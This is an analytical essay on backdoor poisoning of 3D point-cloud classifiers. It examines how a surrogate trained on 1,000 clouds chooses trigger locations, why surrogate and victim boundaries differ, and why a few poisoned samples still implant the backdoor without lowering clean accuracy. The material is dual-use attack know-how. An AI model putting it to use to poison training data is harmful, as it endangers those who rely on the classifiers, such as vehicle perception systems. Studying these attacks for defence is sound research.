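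The result does not carry over to a surrogate and a clean victim, because the paired networks in these experiments share an architecture and a training-set size. If the surrogate has an error rate of 25% and the clean victim has one of 11.5%, their disagreement rate cannot equal both. The result can still hold approximately when the dataset is as small as the attacker's. When Jiang and colleagues trained on only 2,000 pictures, errors were far higher, but disagreement between networks trained on different data stayed within about 10% of the error rate. Two surrogates trained on separate sets of 1,000 clouds might therefore disagree about as often as each is wrong. From this the attacker could learn how much surrogates vary among themselves, but nothing directly about the victim.

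Calibration can also fail completely on triggered clouds. In an "intrinsic backdoor", for example, a single added point misleads even a clean classifier. If every training run makes the same mistake on every cloud with such a point, disagreement is zero and the error rate is 100%. This agreement would help an attacker, but disagreement on clean clouds can't predict it. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that none of this earlier work gives conditions under which independently trained models will agree.

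### Gradient alignment

Research on transfer has a measure that is closer to what the location search needs. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, compare how two models respond to small changes in an input. For each model they take the input gradient, the direction in which changing the input raises the loss fastest. Write ℓ̂ for the surrogate's loss and ℓ for the target model's. If an attacker changes the input x by a small vector δ, the target's loss becomes approximately

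ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x).

The attacker knows only the surrogate, so the best change of length r follows the surrogate's gradient, δ = r ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖. Substituting this gives the increase in the target's loss:

r (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ = r ‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full knowledge of the target would achieve r ‖∇ℓ‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the best possible increase that the transferred attack achieves. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and negative if the transferred change actually helps the target. The formula contains neither model's boundary. In the thought experiment with the two S-shaped curves, the gradients point the same way everywhere, so the cosine is 1 although the boundaries are far apart.

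Demontis and colleagues tested the measure on handwritten eights and nines, training the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on a separate 5,900. They used support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and neural networks, with a simpler and a more complex version of each. When a surrogate and target had a higher cosine, the attacks designed on them were more similar, and the surrogate's attack came closer to working as well as the target's. Simpler surrogates, which learn smoother functions, transferred better on average, even when trained on only 20% of the surrogate data. A surrogate trained on a small dataset can therefore still be useful, but over-fitting to that dataset might ruin it. Xiang and colleagues regard over-fitting as inevitable on their own small dataset.

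Those results concern evasion. Demontis and colleagues also studied poisoning, but only attacks meant to raise a model's overall error, not backdoors. In the poisoning experiments, the best surrogates were generally those whose complexity matched the target's, because their gradients were better aligned with the target's. Measuring alignment directly requires access to the target, as they also point out, so an attacker can use the cosine to explain a success or failure afterwards but not to certify a surrogate in advance.

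Later work supports this idea, mostly for models that are similar in a specific way. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) relates transfer to how networks arrange features internally. Attacks transferred 98% of the time between models with the most similar arrangements, 33% at intermediate similarity and 5% at the lowest. The paper also proves that rotating a model's internal representation leaves the best attack directions unchanged, so two networks can have quite different internal values and still be vulnerable to the same attacks. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that transfer between linear models depends directly on their similarity. Its experiments measure similarity by matching labels. This makes sense for linear models because a single set of weights fixes both the boundary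 and the gradient's direction at every input. In a deep network, the gradient's direction varies from input to input, so matching labels on typical inputs does not imply matching gradients elsewhere.

Alignment also depends on how the models were trained. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and found that models hardened against attacks align better with hardened surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when their architectures and sizes are very different. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) objects that the usual cosine measure treats every pixel as actively contributing, although hardened models suppress many of the less sensitive regions.

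Other recent results show that the cosine alone does not determine transfer. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared an ensemble of models of the fruit fly's visual system with convolutional networks trained for the same motion-detection task. The fly models' gradients were more alike, with a mean cosine of 0.14. At a fixed perturbation size, 61% of attacks transferred between fly models, compared with 50% between convolutional networks of the same size. But when Dhawan limited each attack to the smallest perturbation that fooled its source model, only 15% transferred between fly models, compared with 29% between convolutional networks.

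Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, found that attacks between two types of detector transferred over four times more strongly in one direction than the other. Cosine similarity cannot explain this, because it is the same in both directions. The cause was a poorly fitted surrogate, and fitting it correctly removed the difference. A surrogate's quality can therefore matter as much as its resemblance to the target.

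To apply the measure to the location search, we would compute the gradient of each classifier's target posterior with respect to the inserted point's location c, and take the cosine between the two gradients. Each gradient has only three components. In three dimensions, two random directions have a cosine above 0.5 a quarter of the time, whereas in the 784 dimensions of a handwritten digit image they almost never do. A high cosine at one location is therefore weak evidence that surrogate and victim agree, and a meaningful comparison would need many locations.

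Even perfect alignment at every location would not guarantee the same choice. Suppose that an inserted point affects the posterior in only two separate regions, H and K. In the surrogate, the mean target posterior rises by up to 0.05 in H and 0.01 in K. In the clean victim, it rises by up to 0.01 in H and 0.05 in K. The two landscapes otherwise have the same shape, so their gradients point the same way wherever they are nonzero, giving a cosine of 1. With ε = 0.02, the search would choose a location in H on the surrogate and one in K on the clean victim. The choice depends on how much the posterior rises in each region, which the cosine does not measure.

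## Why the decision boundaries differ

The surrogate and the clean victim train on different point clouds, start from different random weights and may have different architectures. Each difference can change the decision boundary, even if, as Xiang and colleagues assume, both datasets come from the same distribution. Some differences mostly shift the boundary, which matters little to the location search. Others make the two classifiers rank trigger locations differently, so the search can pick a poor one.

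### Small samples

Chance alone can move a boundary, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let a single number x describe each object, and let x follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in both classes. If the classes are equally common, the best boundary is halfway between their means. A classifier that has to estimate the means from n samples per class puts its boundary at

b = (x̄ₛ + x̄ₜ) / 2,

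where x̄ₛ and x̄ₜ are the sample means of the source and target classes. Each sample mean has variance σ²/n, so their sum has variance 2σ²/n. Halving the sum divides the variance by four, which leaves σ²/(2n), so b has a standard deviation of σ/√(2n).

The attacker's 1,000 ModelNet40 clouds average 25 per class, which gives the surrogate's boundary a standard deviation of 0.141σ. The trainer's 8,843 clouds average about 221 per class, which gives the victim's boundary a standard deviation of 0.048σ. The samples are independent, so the variances add, and the gap between the two boundaries has a standard deviation of 0.149σ. About 90% of the gap's variance comes from the attacker's sample, so even unlimited data for the trainer would reduce the gap's standard deviation only to 0.141σ.

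Suppose the class means are 4σ apart. The best classifier is then wrong on 2.3% of inputs, and a gap of 0.149σ puts about 0.8% of inputs between the boundaries, so the two classifiers give almost all inputs the same label. Their probabilities agree less closely. The odds of the target class, p/(1 − p), change by a factor of 1.8 over a distance of 0.149σ, so where one classifier has a target posterior of 0.023, the other might have 0.041 or 0.013. But both posteriors rise with x, so the two classifiers still rank all locations in the same order.

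In more than one dimension, a boundary can tilt as well as shift. Suppose each object has 100 independent measurements, each with standard deviation σ, and the class means are still 4σ apart. The classifier puts its boundary midway between the sample means, at right angles to the line joining them, so it must estimate the direction of that line. The typical cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.82 with 25 samples per class and 0.97 with 221, and the cosine between the two estimated directions is about 0.79. Tilt makes the surrogate's and victim's rankings agree less, because a change that moves an object towards the target class along the surrogate's direction may move it much less along the victim's.

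Unlike in the example, the coordinates of a real cloud are not independent, real classes are not bell-shaped, and a network can draw curved boundaries. Classes also differ in size. According to the counts in *Class-Level Confidence Based 3D Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022), ModelNet40 has nearly ten airplanes for every bowl, and a random draw of 1,000 clouds would include only about six bowls. With six samples in one class, the standard deviation of the boundary is at least 0.20σ, however large the other class is.

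Published accuracies give a rough idea of how good a classifier trained on so few clouds can be. *Class-Level Confidence Based 3D Semi-Supervised Learning* reports results for a transformer, an attention-based network, with different shares of ModelNet40's 9,843 training labels:

| Share of labels | Labelled clouds | Overall accuracy | Mean accuracy per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 197 | 71.1% | 61.0% |
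| 5% | about 492 | 77.1% | 69.2% |
| 10% | about 984 | 84.6% | 77.2% |

The last row is very close in size to the attacker's set of 1,000 clouds. Average per-class accuracy is lower than overall accuracy because the network does worse on small classes, so a surrogate with good overall accuracy may still do poorly on the attacker's chosen pair of classes. On ScanObjectNN, a dataset of real scanned objects, the same network reached only 56.6% accuracy with 5% of the labels, although the dataset has just 15 classes.

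A PointNet is closer to the actual surrogate. *Revisiting Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2022) trained one with a quarter of the usual channels on ten random draws of 500 labelled ModelNet40 clouds. The error rate averaged 24.75%, with a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points. The choice of clouds therefore hardly affected the number of mistakes, although it may well have affected which mistakes the network made. *DHGCN* (2024) reached 86.1% accuracy with 10% of the data, but its features came from earlier training without labels. An error rate between 15% and 25% therefore seems realistic for the surrogate, compared with 11.5% for the clean PointNet victim. If the surrogate's error rate were 15%, the two models would have to disagree on at least 3.5% of clean test clouds.

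### Over-fitting and extreme posteriors

Xiang and colleagues trained the surrogate for 250 passes through its dataset. Once a network labels all its training clouds correctly, further training can still reduce the cross-entropy loss by making the network's scores larger, which pushes the posteriors towards 0 and 1 without changing any predicted label.

Larger scores obviously damage probability agreement. They can also damage ranking agreement, because the search averages posteriors over many clouds. Suppose the surrogate's scores are exactly four times the clean victim's, so that both have the same boundary, and consider two chairs and two trigger locations:

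| | Chair 1 | Chair 2 | Mean "toilet" posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean victim, point at A | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Clean victim, point at B | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Surrogate, point at A | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Surrogate, point at B | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

For each chair, the surrogate and the clean victim rank A and B in the same order. But averaged over all the chairs, the clean victim's posterior is higher at A and the surrogate's is higher at B. This can happen because the posteriors are extreme, so the comparison of averages depends mostly on the few point clouds nearest each classifier's boundary.

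Over-fitting can also bend the surrogate's boundary around individual training clouds. The search makes this worse by measuring the effect of an inserted point on those same clouds. If the surrogate has memorised an oddly shaped chair, a point beside it may raise the "toilet" posterior only because the changed cloud no longer matches the memorised one. The clean victim has never trained on that chair, so there is no reason to expect it to respond the same way. The two models then agree less on rankings and boundaries, but the surrogate's accuracy on new clouds might not show this.

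### Starting weights and training order

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can still differ, as Jiang and colleagues' disagreement rates show. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) lists parallel computation on graphics processors as a source of randomness, besides the starting weights and the order of the examples.

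Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, measured how different the boundaries are. They drew three photographs at random from CIFAR-10 and took the plane through them in pixel space. They then had two networks classify 2,500 points on this plane and computed the share that received the same label from both. The reproducibility score is the average over 500 such planes. These are the scores for pairs of training runs of the same architecture with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method:

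| Architecture | Reproducibility | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Each ResNet-18 is wrong on 4.7% of test photographs, so two of them can disagree on at most 9.4%, but they disagree on 16.3% of the points on the planes between photographs. Label agreement on ordinary inputs therefore overstates how closely the boundaries match. The match also depends on the training method, which an attacker does not know. ResNet-18's reproducibility fell to 79.8% with Adam, another common method, and rose to 87.2% with one that favours solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights.

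The amount of over-fitting also affects reproducibility. When Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18, the boundaries were least reproducible in networks only just large enough to fit their training data. With 20% of the training labels wrong, the class regions of these networks broke into many small pieces, which changed from run to run. Much wider networks also fitted the data, including the wrong labels, but their boundaries were smooth and similar across runs. The same pattern appeared when the starting weights were identical and only the data sample varied. So a surrogate that fits its 1,000 clouds perfectly need not have erratic boundaries if the network is large enough.

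Those results are from 2022 and concern photographs. More recent studies differ on how much a boundary depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small change alters the label. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8%, and the best and worst seeds were 83% apart. Picard found in 2021 that the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1% across 50 seeds. Networks with nearly the same accuracy may therefore have boundaries at very different distances from the inputs. However, some of the variation could come from the proofs, since the program can't always prove that a robust network is robust.

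*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found more stability on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It measured the length of the change needed to push an image across the boundary, using five seeds for each type of training. The length varied less across seeds for one image than across images for one seed. The distance to the boundary therefore depends partly on the image, which is encouraging for the use of a surrogate. But the lengths don't show whether the nearest boundary is in the same direction in every network.

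Easy inputs can also hide differences between networks. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 variants on ImageNet and changed one thing at a time, including the starting weights, the data order, the architecture and even the training images, which they replaced with a separate set. Error consistency was about 0.7 whatever they changed, on a scale where 0 means two networks' mistakes overlap only by chance and 1 means both are wrong on exactly the same images. At the networks' average accuracy of 69%, two networks were therefore both right or both wrong on about 87% of images.

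Much of this agreement came from images that were very easy or very hard. The 13 variants were all right on 48.2% of the images and all wrong on 14.3%. When Meding and colleagues removed both groups, consistency fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. Some drop was inevitable, since they removed only images on which every pair agreed. But the remaining 37.5% are the images that show whether two networks have similar boundaries, and on those the networks often made almost independent mistakes. Accuracy on ordinary chairs and toilets would also be a poor guide to how two point-cloud classifiers treat borderline cases.

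### Architecture

The attacker has to choose the surrogate's architecture without knowing the victim's. In Somepalli and colleagues' comparison, convolutional networks had similar class regions, while fully connected networks, MLP-Mixers and vision transformers differed substantially from them and from each other. ResNet-18 was right on 95.3% of the test images and the vision transformer on 75.5%, so the two must disagree on at least 19.8% of them. That doesn't fit Somepalli and colleagues' conclusion that the two make similar predictions on test data despite dramatic differences in their boundaries. Part of the difference in boundaries may therefore come from the transformer being poorly fitted rather than from its architecture.

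*FlowGenesis* (2026) studied networks whose structure develops during training. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, networks that started at different sizes gave the same label to 90.8–91.0% of inputs. Networks that started at the same size but with different seeds agreed on 90.3–91.5%, so the starting size made almost no difference to label agreement. The paper adds that this agreement does not imply identical boundaries.

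None of these experiments tests how networks respond to inserted points, where differences between point-cloud architectures have a more direct effect. DGCNN combines each point with its neighbours, so a location where one isolated point strongly affects a PointNet surrogate may be a poor place for a dense cluster in DGCNN. Differences in architecture can therefore reduce agreement between the two networks' rankings of trigger locations, even if both classify ordinary clouds equally well.

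### Critical points

Max pooling can also make point-cloud networks respond differently, because each network keeps only the points with the largest values on its own features. Xiang and colleagues suggest that these critical points may be very different for two classifiers, so that one network discards a point the other depends on.

The cloud of five points from the introduction to PointNet makes this easy to see. There, the three features were the coordinates x, y and z, and the critical points were A, B and D. Suppose a second network has the features x + y, y + z and x + z:

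| Point | x + y | y + z | x + z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.0 | **1.2** | 0.6 |
| C | **1.1** | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.9 | **1.3** |
| E | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The second network's critical points are B, C and D. Deleting A changes only the first network's features, while deleting C changes only the second's. A point inserted at (0.5, 0.5, 0.65) becomes a critical point in the first network because its z-coordinate exceeds D's 0.6. In the second network, the same point's features are 1.0, 1.15 and 1.15, all below the existing maxima, so it has no effect. The two networks could agree on the label of every clean cloud and still rank this location differently.

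A point farther out, at (0.5, 0.5, 1.0), becomes critical in both networks. Differences in critical points are therefore likely to matter most close to the object, where an inserted point barely exceeds the existing maxima. However, the search selects the closest location that meets its threshold. A cluster of 32 points reduces the risk somewhat, because only some of its points have to exceed a maximum.

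*Understanding Key Point Cloud Features for Development Three-dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (2022) ran a similar test by using one network to choose which points to delete from a cloud and then deleting them from another network's input. The baseline attack's success rate fell by more than 20% when the points were chosen with PointNet and the target was any of three other networks. The points that mattered to PointNet were therefore less important to the other networks, though the experiment does not separate differences in max pooling from other effects of architecture. Xiang and colleagues suggest that differing critical points may explain poor transfer, but they do not measure how much the critical points of two clean classifiers overlap.

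### How well evasion attacks transfer

Differing decision boundaries were proposed as an explanation for the poor transfer of evasion attacks. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* found that its attacks aimed at a specific wrong class hardly transferred, even to a PointNet that differed only in its starting weights. Attacks aimed at any wrong class transferred less well than similar attacks on images. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* also found poor transfer between PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN.

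Later attacks improved on this by making the changes less specific to the surrogate. *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019) required the altered point cloud to keep fooling the surrogate after an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, had reconstructed it. This raised the transfer rate by up to 40%, but Xiang and colleagues report that the success rate was still below 65%, even though the attacker used the victim's training data.

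Rates reported since then vary widely. The table gives success rates from *Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack* (2024) and *Topo-ADV* (2026) for attacks designed on PointNet and tested on DGCNN, both with ModelNet40. 3D-Adv is the attack from *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*.

| Attack | *Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack* | *Topo-ADV* |
|---|---|---|
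| 3D-Adv | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| AdvPC | 14.6% | 22.4% |
| The paper's own attack | 64.3% | 22.9% |

The AdvPC figures differ by half although the networks and dataset are the same, so the rates depend on the experimental set-up as well as on the models, and are not evidence that transfer got worse between 2024 and 2026. In *Topo-ADV*, the best attack in this direction was the earlier PF-Attack, at 24.8%. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) tested PF-Attack on two other datasets, ShapeNet Part and ModelNet10. On one of them, attacks designed on DGCNN transferred to three other networks 17–31% of the time under a tight limit on the change and 30–41% under a looser one. In the same experiments, the rates for 3D-Adv were mostly between 1% and 2%.

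Transfer rates also depend on which network is the surrogate and which is the victim. In *Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack*, AdvPC transferred from DGCNN to PointNet++ 60.1% of the time but from DGCNN to PointNet only 6.9%. The paper's own attack reached 82.8% from PointNet to PointNet++ but 56.9% the other way. A single similarity score for each pair of networks could not account for the gap between the two directions.

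These results show that two point-cloud classifiers can respond very differently to the same altered cloud, but an evasion attack needs much more agreement between them than the location search does. An evasion attack must push the cloud across the victim's boundary without any help from training, so it fails if the boundaries differ in the wrong place. The search only needs to rank locations reasonably well, and it has far less opportunity to over-fit the surrogate. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) attributes poor transfer to high-dimensional, cloud-specific changes that over-fit the surrogate. An evasion attack that moves every point of a 2,048-point cloud can adjust 6,144 numbers for each cloud, while the search chooses just three coordinates, once, for all the source-class clouds. If that explanation is right, locations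 should transfer better than evasion attacks, although we cannot tell from the evasion results how much better.

### Inputs outside the data

Clean data contain practically no triggered inputs, however many clouds either side collects, so even unlimited data would not force the classifiers to agree on them. Suppose two numbers describe each object: its shape x, and the amount z of material floating beside it. A classifier computes the log-odds of the target class, log(p/(1 − p)), as

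20(x − 0.5) + wz.

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w is (p − y)z, where y is 1 for the target class and 0 for the source class. In clean data z is always 0, so the slope is also 0 and training leaves w at its random starting value, even with unlimited data.

Suppose w is 10 in the surrogate and −10 in the clean victim. A source object at x = 0.25 has a target posterior of 0.0067 in both. Adding floating material with z = 0.2 raises the posterior to 0.047 in the surrogate, more than the 0.02 rise the search requires, but lowers it to 0.0009 in the clean victim. The two classifiers agree in all four ways on clean inputs, including their exact probabilities, yet they rank triggered inputs in opposite orders. Training on poisoned samples would change this, because z is not zero in those samples.

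Real networks have less freedom than this example suggests. Many training methods include a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, which would shrink w in both classifiers. PointNet also uses the same function h for every point, and the space beside a chair may contain points from wardrobes, tables or airplanes. Both networks therefore learn something about points in that space, but only as parts of other objects. The clean data doesn't determine how they should combine a wardrobe-like point with an otherwise ordinary chair.

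Somepalli and colleagues looked at what image networks do far from their data by giving them random pixels. Each network had large, uniform class regions there, but the label depended on the architecture. DenseNet classified all the random images in one test as "bird", while the vision transformer classified them as "frog" or "automobile". Somepalli and colleagues also prove that any sufficiently smooth network is nearly constant over most of the input space. Suppose its output f lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies

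|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) ‖x − y‖

for all images x and y with n pixel values between 0 and 1. Then for a random image, f is within t of its median value with probability at least

1 − L e^(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. Even if L is 10, which lets f go from 0 to 1 over a tenth of the diagonal of the input space, the output is within 0.1 of the median for at least 91% of random images. The theorem does not determine which class a network assigns to this nearly constant region, so two networks can satisfy it and disagree on almost every random input.

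The image results show that good accuracy on clean data places few limits on a model's behaviour on other inputs. This lack of constraint can reduce any of the four kinds of agreement, including label agreement, which the other causes leave largely intact on ordinary inputs. The results do not show that the surrogate and the clean victim disagree about triggered chairs, because a triggered chair, with only 32 points added to 2,048, is much closer to the training data than random pixels are.

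### When the data do not share a distribution

A larger sample would reduce the random differences between surrogate and victim but not correct a systematic difference between their data. Xiang and colleagues exclude most systematic differences by splitting each benchmark between the attacker and the trainer. One remains, which is that the trainer randomly keeps half of each cloud's points while the surrogate uses them all. Each original critical point therefore has a 50% chance of being missing from the victim's input. The largest value of each feature can only stay the same or fall when there are fewer points, so an inserted point that is kept may become critical more easily. The effect is probably small for dense clouds, because a neighbouring point can often replace a missing one.

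Differences in alignment can cause a much larger mismatch. If the trainer's chairs are rotated by 10° relative to the attacker's, a location at a distance of 1 from the axis of rotation ends up 0.17 away from the corresponding part of the chair, about four times the radius of the smallest trigger in the experiments. A good trigger location on the surrogate may be beside the chair's armrest, but the same coordinate lies elsewhere relative to the chair in the trainer's clouds. With a consistent rotation, the two classifiers can still agree on every label if each receives data in its own orientation, but the ranking of coordinates as trigger locations can change completely.

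A different sensor can also change which parts of an object have points. Clouds sampled from a computer-drawn model cover all its sides, while a scanner on a car records only the surfaces facing it. In a complete cloud, the points on a pedestrian's back can keep a point inserted behind the person from becoming critical. A one-sided scan from the front lacks those points, so the inserted point's chance of becoming critical, and therefore its rank as a trigger location, may be quite different in the two datasets. Sensors that differ only in density would have a similar but milder effect.

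The effect of class balance is easier to analyse. Suppose the attacker keeps equal numbers of KITTI's vehicles and humans, as Xiang and colleagues did, but the trainer's data contain nine vehicles for every human. If both classifiers learn the correct posteriors, the trainer's odds of "vehicle" are nine times the attacker's for every input, so a posterior of 0.023 becomes 0.17. In the Gaussian example with means 4σ apart, the boundary moves by (σ/4) ln 9, or 0.55σ, which is nearly four times the standard deviation of the gap caused by sampling. The classifiers' boundaries and probabilities agree much less, but both classifiers still rank locations identically for any one pedestrian. The ranking could change only if the posteriors are averaged over several pedestrians.

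With more than two classes, the ranking of trigger positions can change even for a single object. Suppose that, under the surrogate, adding a point to a chair at position A gives posteriors of 0.94 for "chair" and 0.06 for "toilet", while adding it at B gives 0.45 for "chair", 0.05 for "toilet" and 0.50 for "bathtub". A has the higher toilet posterior, so it ranks first. If bathtubs are ten times rarer relative to the other two classes in the trainer's data than in the surrogate's, B's toilet posterior rises to 0.09 while A's stays at 0.06, so B ranks first.

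## What the point-cloud experiments show

If the surrogate and the clean victim respond differently to inserted points, a location chosen using the surrogate may be poor for the victim. Xiang and colleagues tested the method on 108 poisoned classifiers, and the attack worked on all of them. This is weaker evidence for the surrogate than it seems, because training on the poisoned samples can make up for a poorly chosen location.

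### Thirty-six attacks on three architectures

Xiang and colleagues trained one PointNet surrogate per dataset, on 1,000 clouds from ModelNet40 or 200 from KITTI. They arbitrarily chose seven pairs of source and target classes from ModelNet40 and used both possible pairs from KITTI. They tested four cluster shapes per pair, for a total of 36 attacks. Each attack added 15 poisoned samples to the ModelNet40 training data (0.17%) or 30 to the KITTI data (1.6%). They then trained a PointNet, a PointNet++ and a DGCNN on each poisoned training set.

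The averages here come from their results for the individual attacks:

| Dataset | Victim | Mean ASR | Lowest ASR | ACC of the clean victim | Lowest ACC of a poisoned victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 95.2% | 90.0% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | 95.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 94.2% | 87.0% | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| KITTI | PointNet | 92.8% | 87.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
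| KITTI | PointNet++ | 92.8% | 87.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| KITTI | DGCNN | 95.2% | 90.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Every attack had an ASR of at least 87%. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 1.3 percentage points, or about 32 of the 2,468 ModelNet40 test clouds, and some poisoned classifiers were slightly more accurate than the clean one. A trainer who checked only accuracy on held-out data would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

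For the first three class pairs, the attack still reached an ASR above 80% with 8 poisoned samples instead of 15, or with clusters of 5 inserted points instead of 32. The small clusters worked even though the trainer's random sampling removes all five points about 3% of the time.

The shape of the cluster also made little difference. On ModelNet40, the mean ASR for the four shapes differed by at most about three percentage points within any architecture. Shape mattered only when the classifier's operator filtered the test clouds for outliers, meaning points unusually close to or far from their two nearest neighbours. In the sofa-to-monitor attack on PointNet, the filter cut the regular grid's ASR from 95% to 2%. The points in the other three shapes were spaced similarly to the object's own, and the ASR for those shapes stayed at 81% or more.

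Some of these rates come from few test clouds. All twelve rates for chairs are whole percentages, which fits a test set of 100 chairs. All twelve for cones are multiples of 5%, which suggests only 20 cones, so a single cone changes the rate by five points. For laptops, three of the shapes also have multiples of 5%, but the regular grid has rates of 95%, 94% and 92%. A test set of 20 laptops cannot produce 94% or 92%, so the number of test clouds seems to have varied between attacks on the same class. The finding that the ASR is high still holds, but differences of a few points between entries mean little.

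Lan, Yang and colleagues (2024) reproduced the attack on ModelNet40 to test a defence, *CloudFort*. They used the same three architectures, with eight class pairs, five of which were new. They call the trigger's location the most critical factor in the attack's success, but they optimised it for every pair, so they did not compare good locations with bad ones.

### The same surrogate used for evasion

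Xiang and colleagues also used their surrogates for an evasion attack. They inserted 32 points into each source-class test cloud and adjusted the points until the surrogate assigned the cloud to the target class. Then they gave the altered clouds to victims trained only on the trainer's clean data. The table compares this attack's success rates with the backdoor's, averaged over the four shapes. PN stands for PointNet and PN++ for PointNet++.

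| Source → target | Backdoor, PN | Backdoor, PN++ | Backdoor, DGCNN | Evasion, PN | Evasion, PN++ | Evasion, DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair → toilet | 93.5% | 95.8% | 91.5% | 11.4% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Vase → curtain | 96.0% | 93.8% | 95.0% | 32.0% | 45.0% | 40.5% |
| Laptop → chair | 98.8% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 10.5% | 0% | 38.9% |
| Night stand → table | 94.7% | 92.2% | 94.7% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
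| Sofa → monitor | 93.3% | 94.8% | 92.8% | 44.7% | 1.1% | 7.2% |
| Cone → lamp | 95.0% | 97.5% | 91.3% | 45.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Airplane → wardrobe | 95.5% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 39.4% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Human → vehicle | 96.0% | 95.6% | 97.8% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Vehicle → human | 89.6% | 89.9% | 92.7% | 28.5% | 0% | 0.3% |

The evasion attack succeeded at most 45.5% of the time, just over half the lowest rate of any single backdoor attack, even though it could fit its 32 points to each test cloud separately. The backdoor used one location for the whole source class.

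The evasion rates may overstate how often the attack succeeds. If there are 20 test cones, the three rates for cones fit only 5, 2 and 3 successes out of 11, so Xiang and colleagues may have counted only the clouds that had fooled the surrogate. The success rate over all test clouds would then be lower. But some later evasion attacks transfer better, so part of the gap comes from the weakness of this attack.

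The evasion attack worked better when the victim shared the surrogate's PointNet architecture. Its average success rate over the nine class pairs was 28.4% on PointNet, 17.7% on DGCNN and 9.1% on PointNet++. The backdoor averaged 94.7%, 94.4% and 94.9%, so for the backdoor, a PointNet surrogate was no more useful against PointNet than against the other two. The backdoor also did not do better on the class pairs where evasion transferred well. On PointNet++, evasion never succeeded for airplane to wardrobe and succeeded 45% of the time for vase to curtain, but the backdoor's success rate was higher for airplane to wardrobe.

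The backdoor's success does not depend on the architecture, and this has two possible explanations. A good trigger location for one network may be good for all of them, or the location may matter little because every network learns the trigger from the poisoned samples wherever it is placed. The ASR would be high in both cases.

### How poisoned samples move the boundary

An evasion attack has to move the altered cloud across a clean victim's decision boundary, but in a backdoor attack the poisoned samples help shape the boundary that the cloud has to cross.

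The earlier example with floating material shows the difference. For an object with shape x and an amount z of floating material, the log-odds of the target class are

20(x − 0.5) + wz.

Training on clean data left w at 10 in the surrogate and −10 in the clean victim. A source object with x = 0.25 and no floating material has log-odds of −5 in both models.

An evasion attacker adds material until the surrogate changes its label, which happens once z exceeds 0.5. At z = 0.6, the surrogate's log-odds for the target class are +1 (a posterior of 0.73), while the clean victim's are −11 (a posterior of 0.00002). The attack fails because the added material raises the target class's log-odds in the surrogate but lowers them in the victim.

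A backdoor attacker adds less material, z = 0.2, to a few source objects and labels them as the target class. For each of these samples, the slope of the loss with respect to w is (p − 1) × 0.2, where p is the target posterior. The slope is negative as long as p is below 1, so gradient descent keeps increasing w. The clean samples have zero slope, so they don't affect w. When w passes 25, the triggered object's log-odds become positive and its predicted label changes to the target class. At w = 50, the log-odds are +5, a posterior of 0.993. An object without floating material still has log-odds of −5.

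In this example, the attack works even though the surrogate's boundary is wrong about floating material. A handful of poisoned samples is enough because no other data affect w, and the victim's clean accuracy does not change. The surrogate and clean victim can disagree because the clean data contain no triggered inputs, and for the same reason the poisoned samples can determine how the victim classifies those inputs.

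The same reasoning applies to the real attack on chairs. If chair is ModelNet40's largest class, the trainer has about 800 clean chairs, all labelled "chair". Almost all the chairs with a cluster at the trigger location are the attacker's 15, which are labelled "toilet". A flexible network can fit both groups by bending its boundary around the triggered chairs. Xiang and colleagues expect this and sketch the target posterior before and after poisoning, but the sketch is not a measurement.

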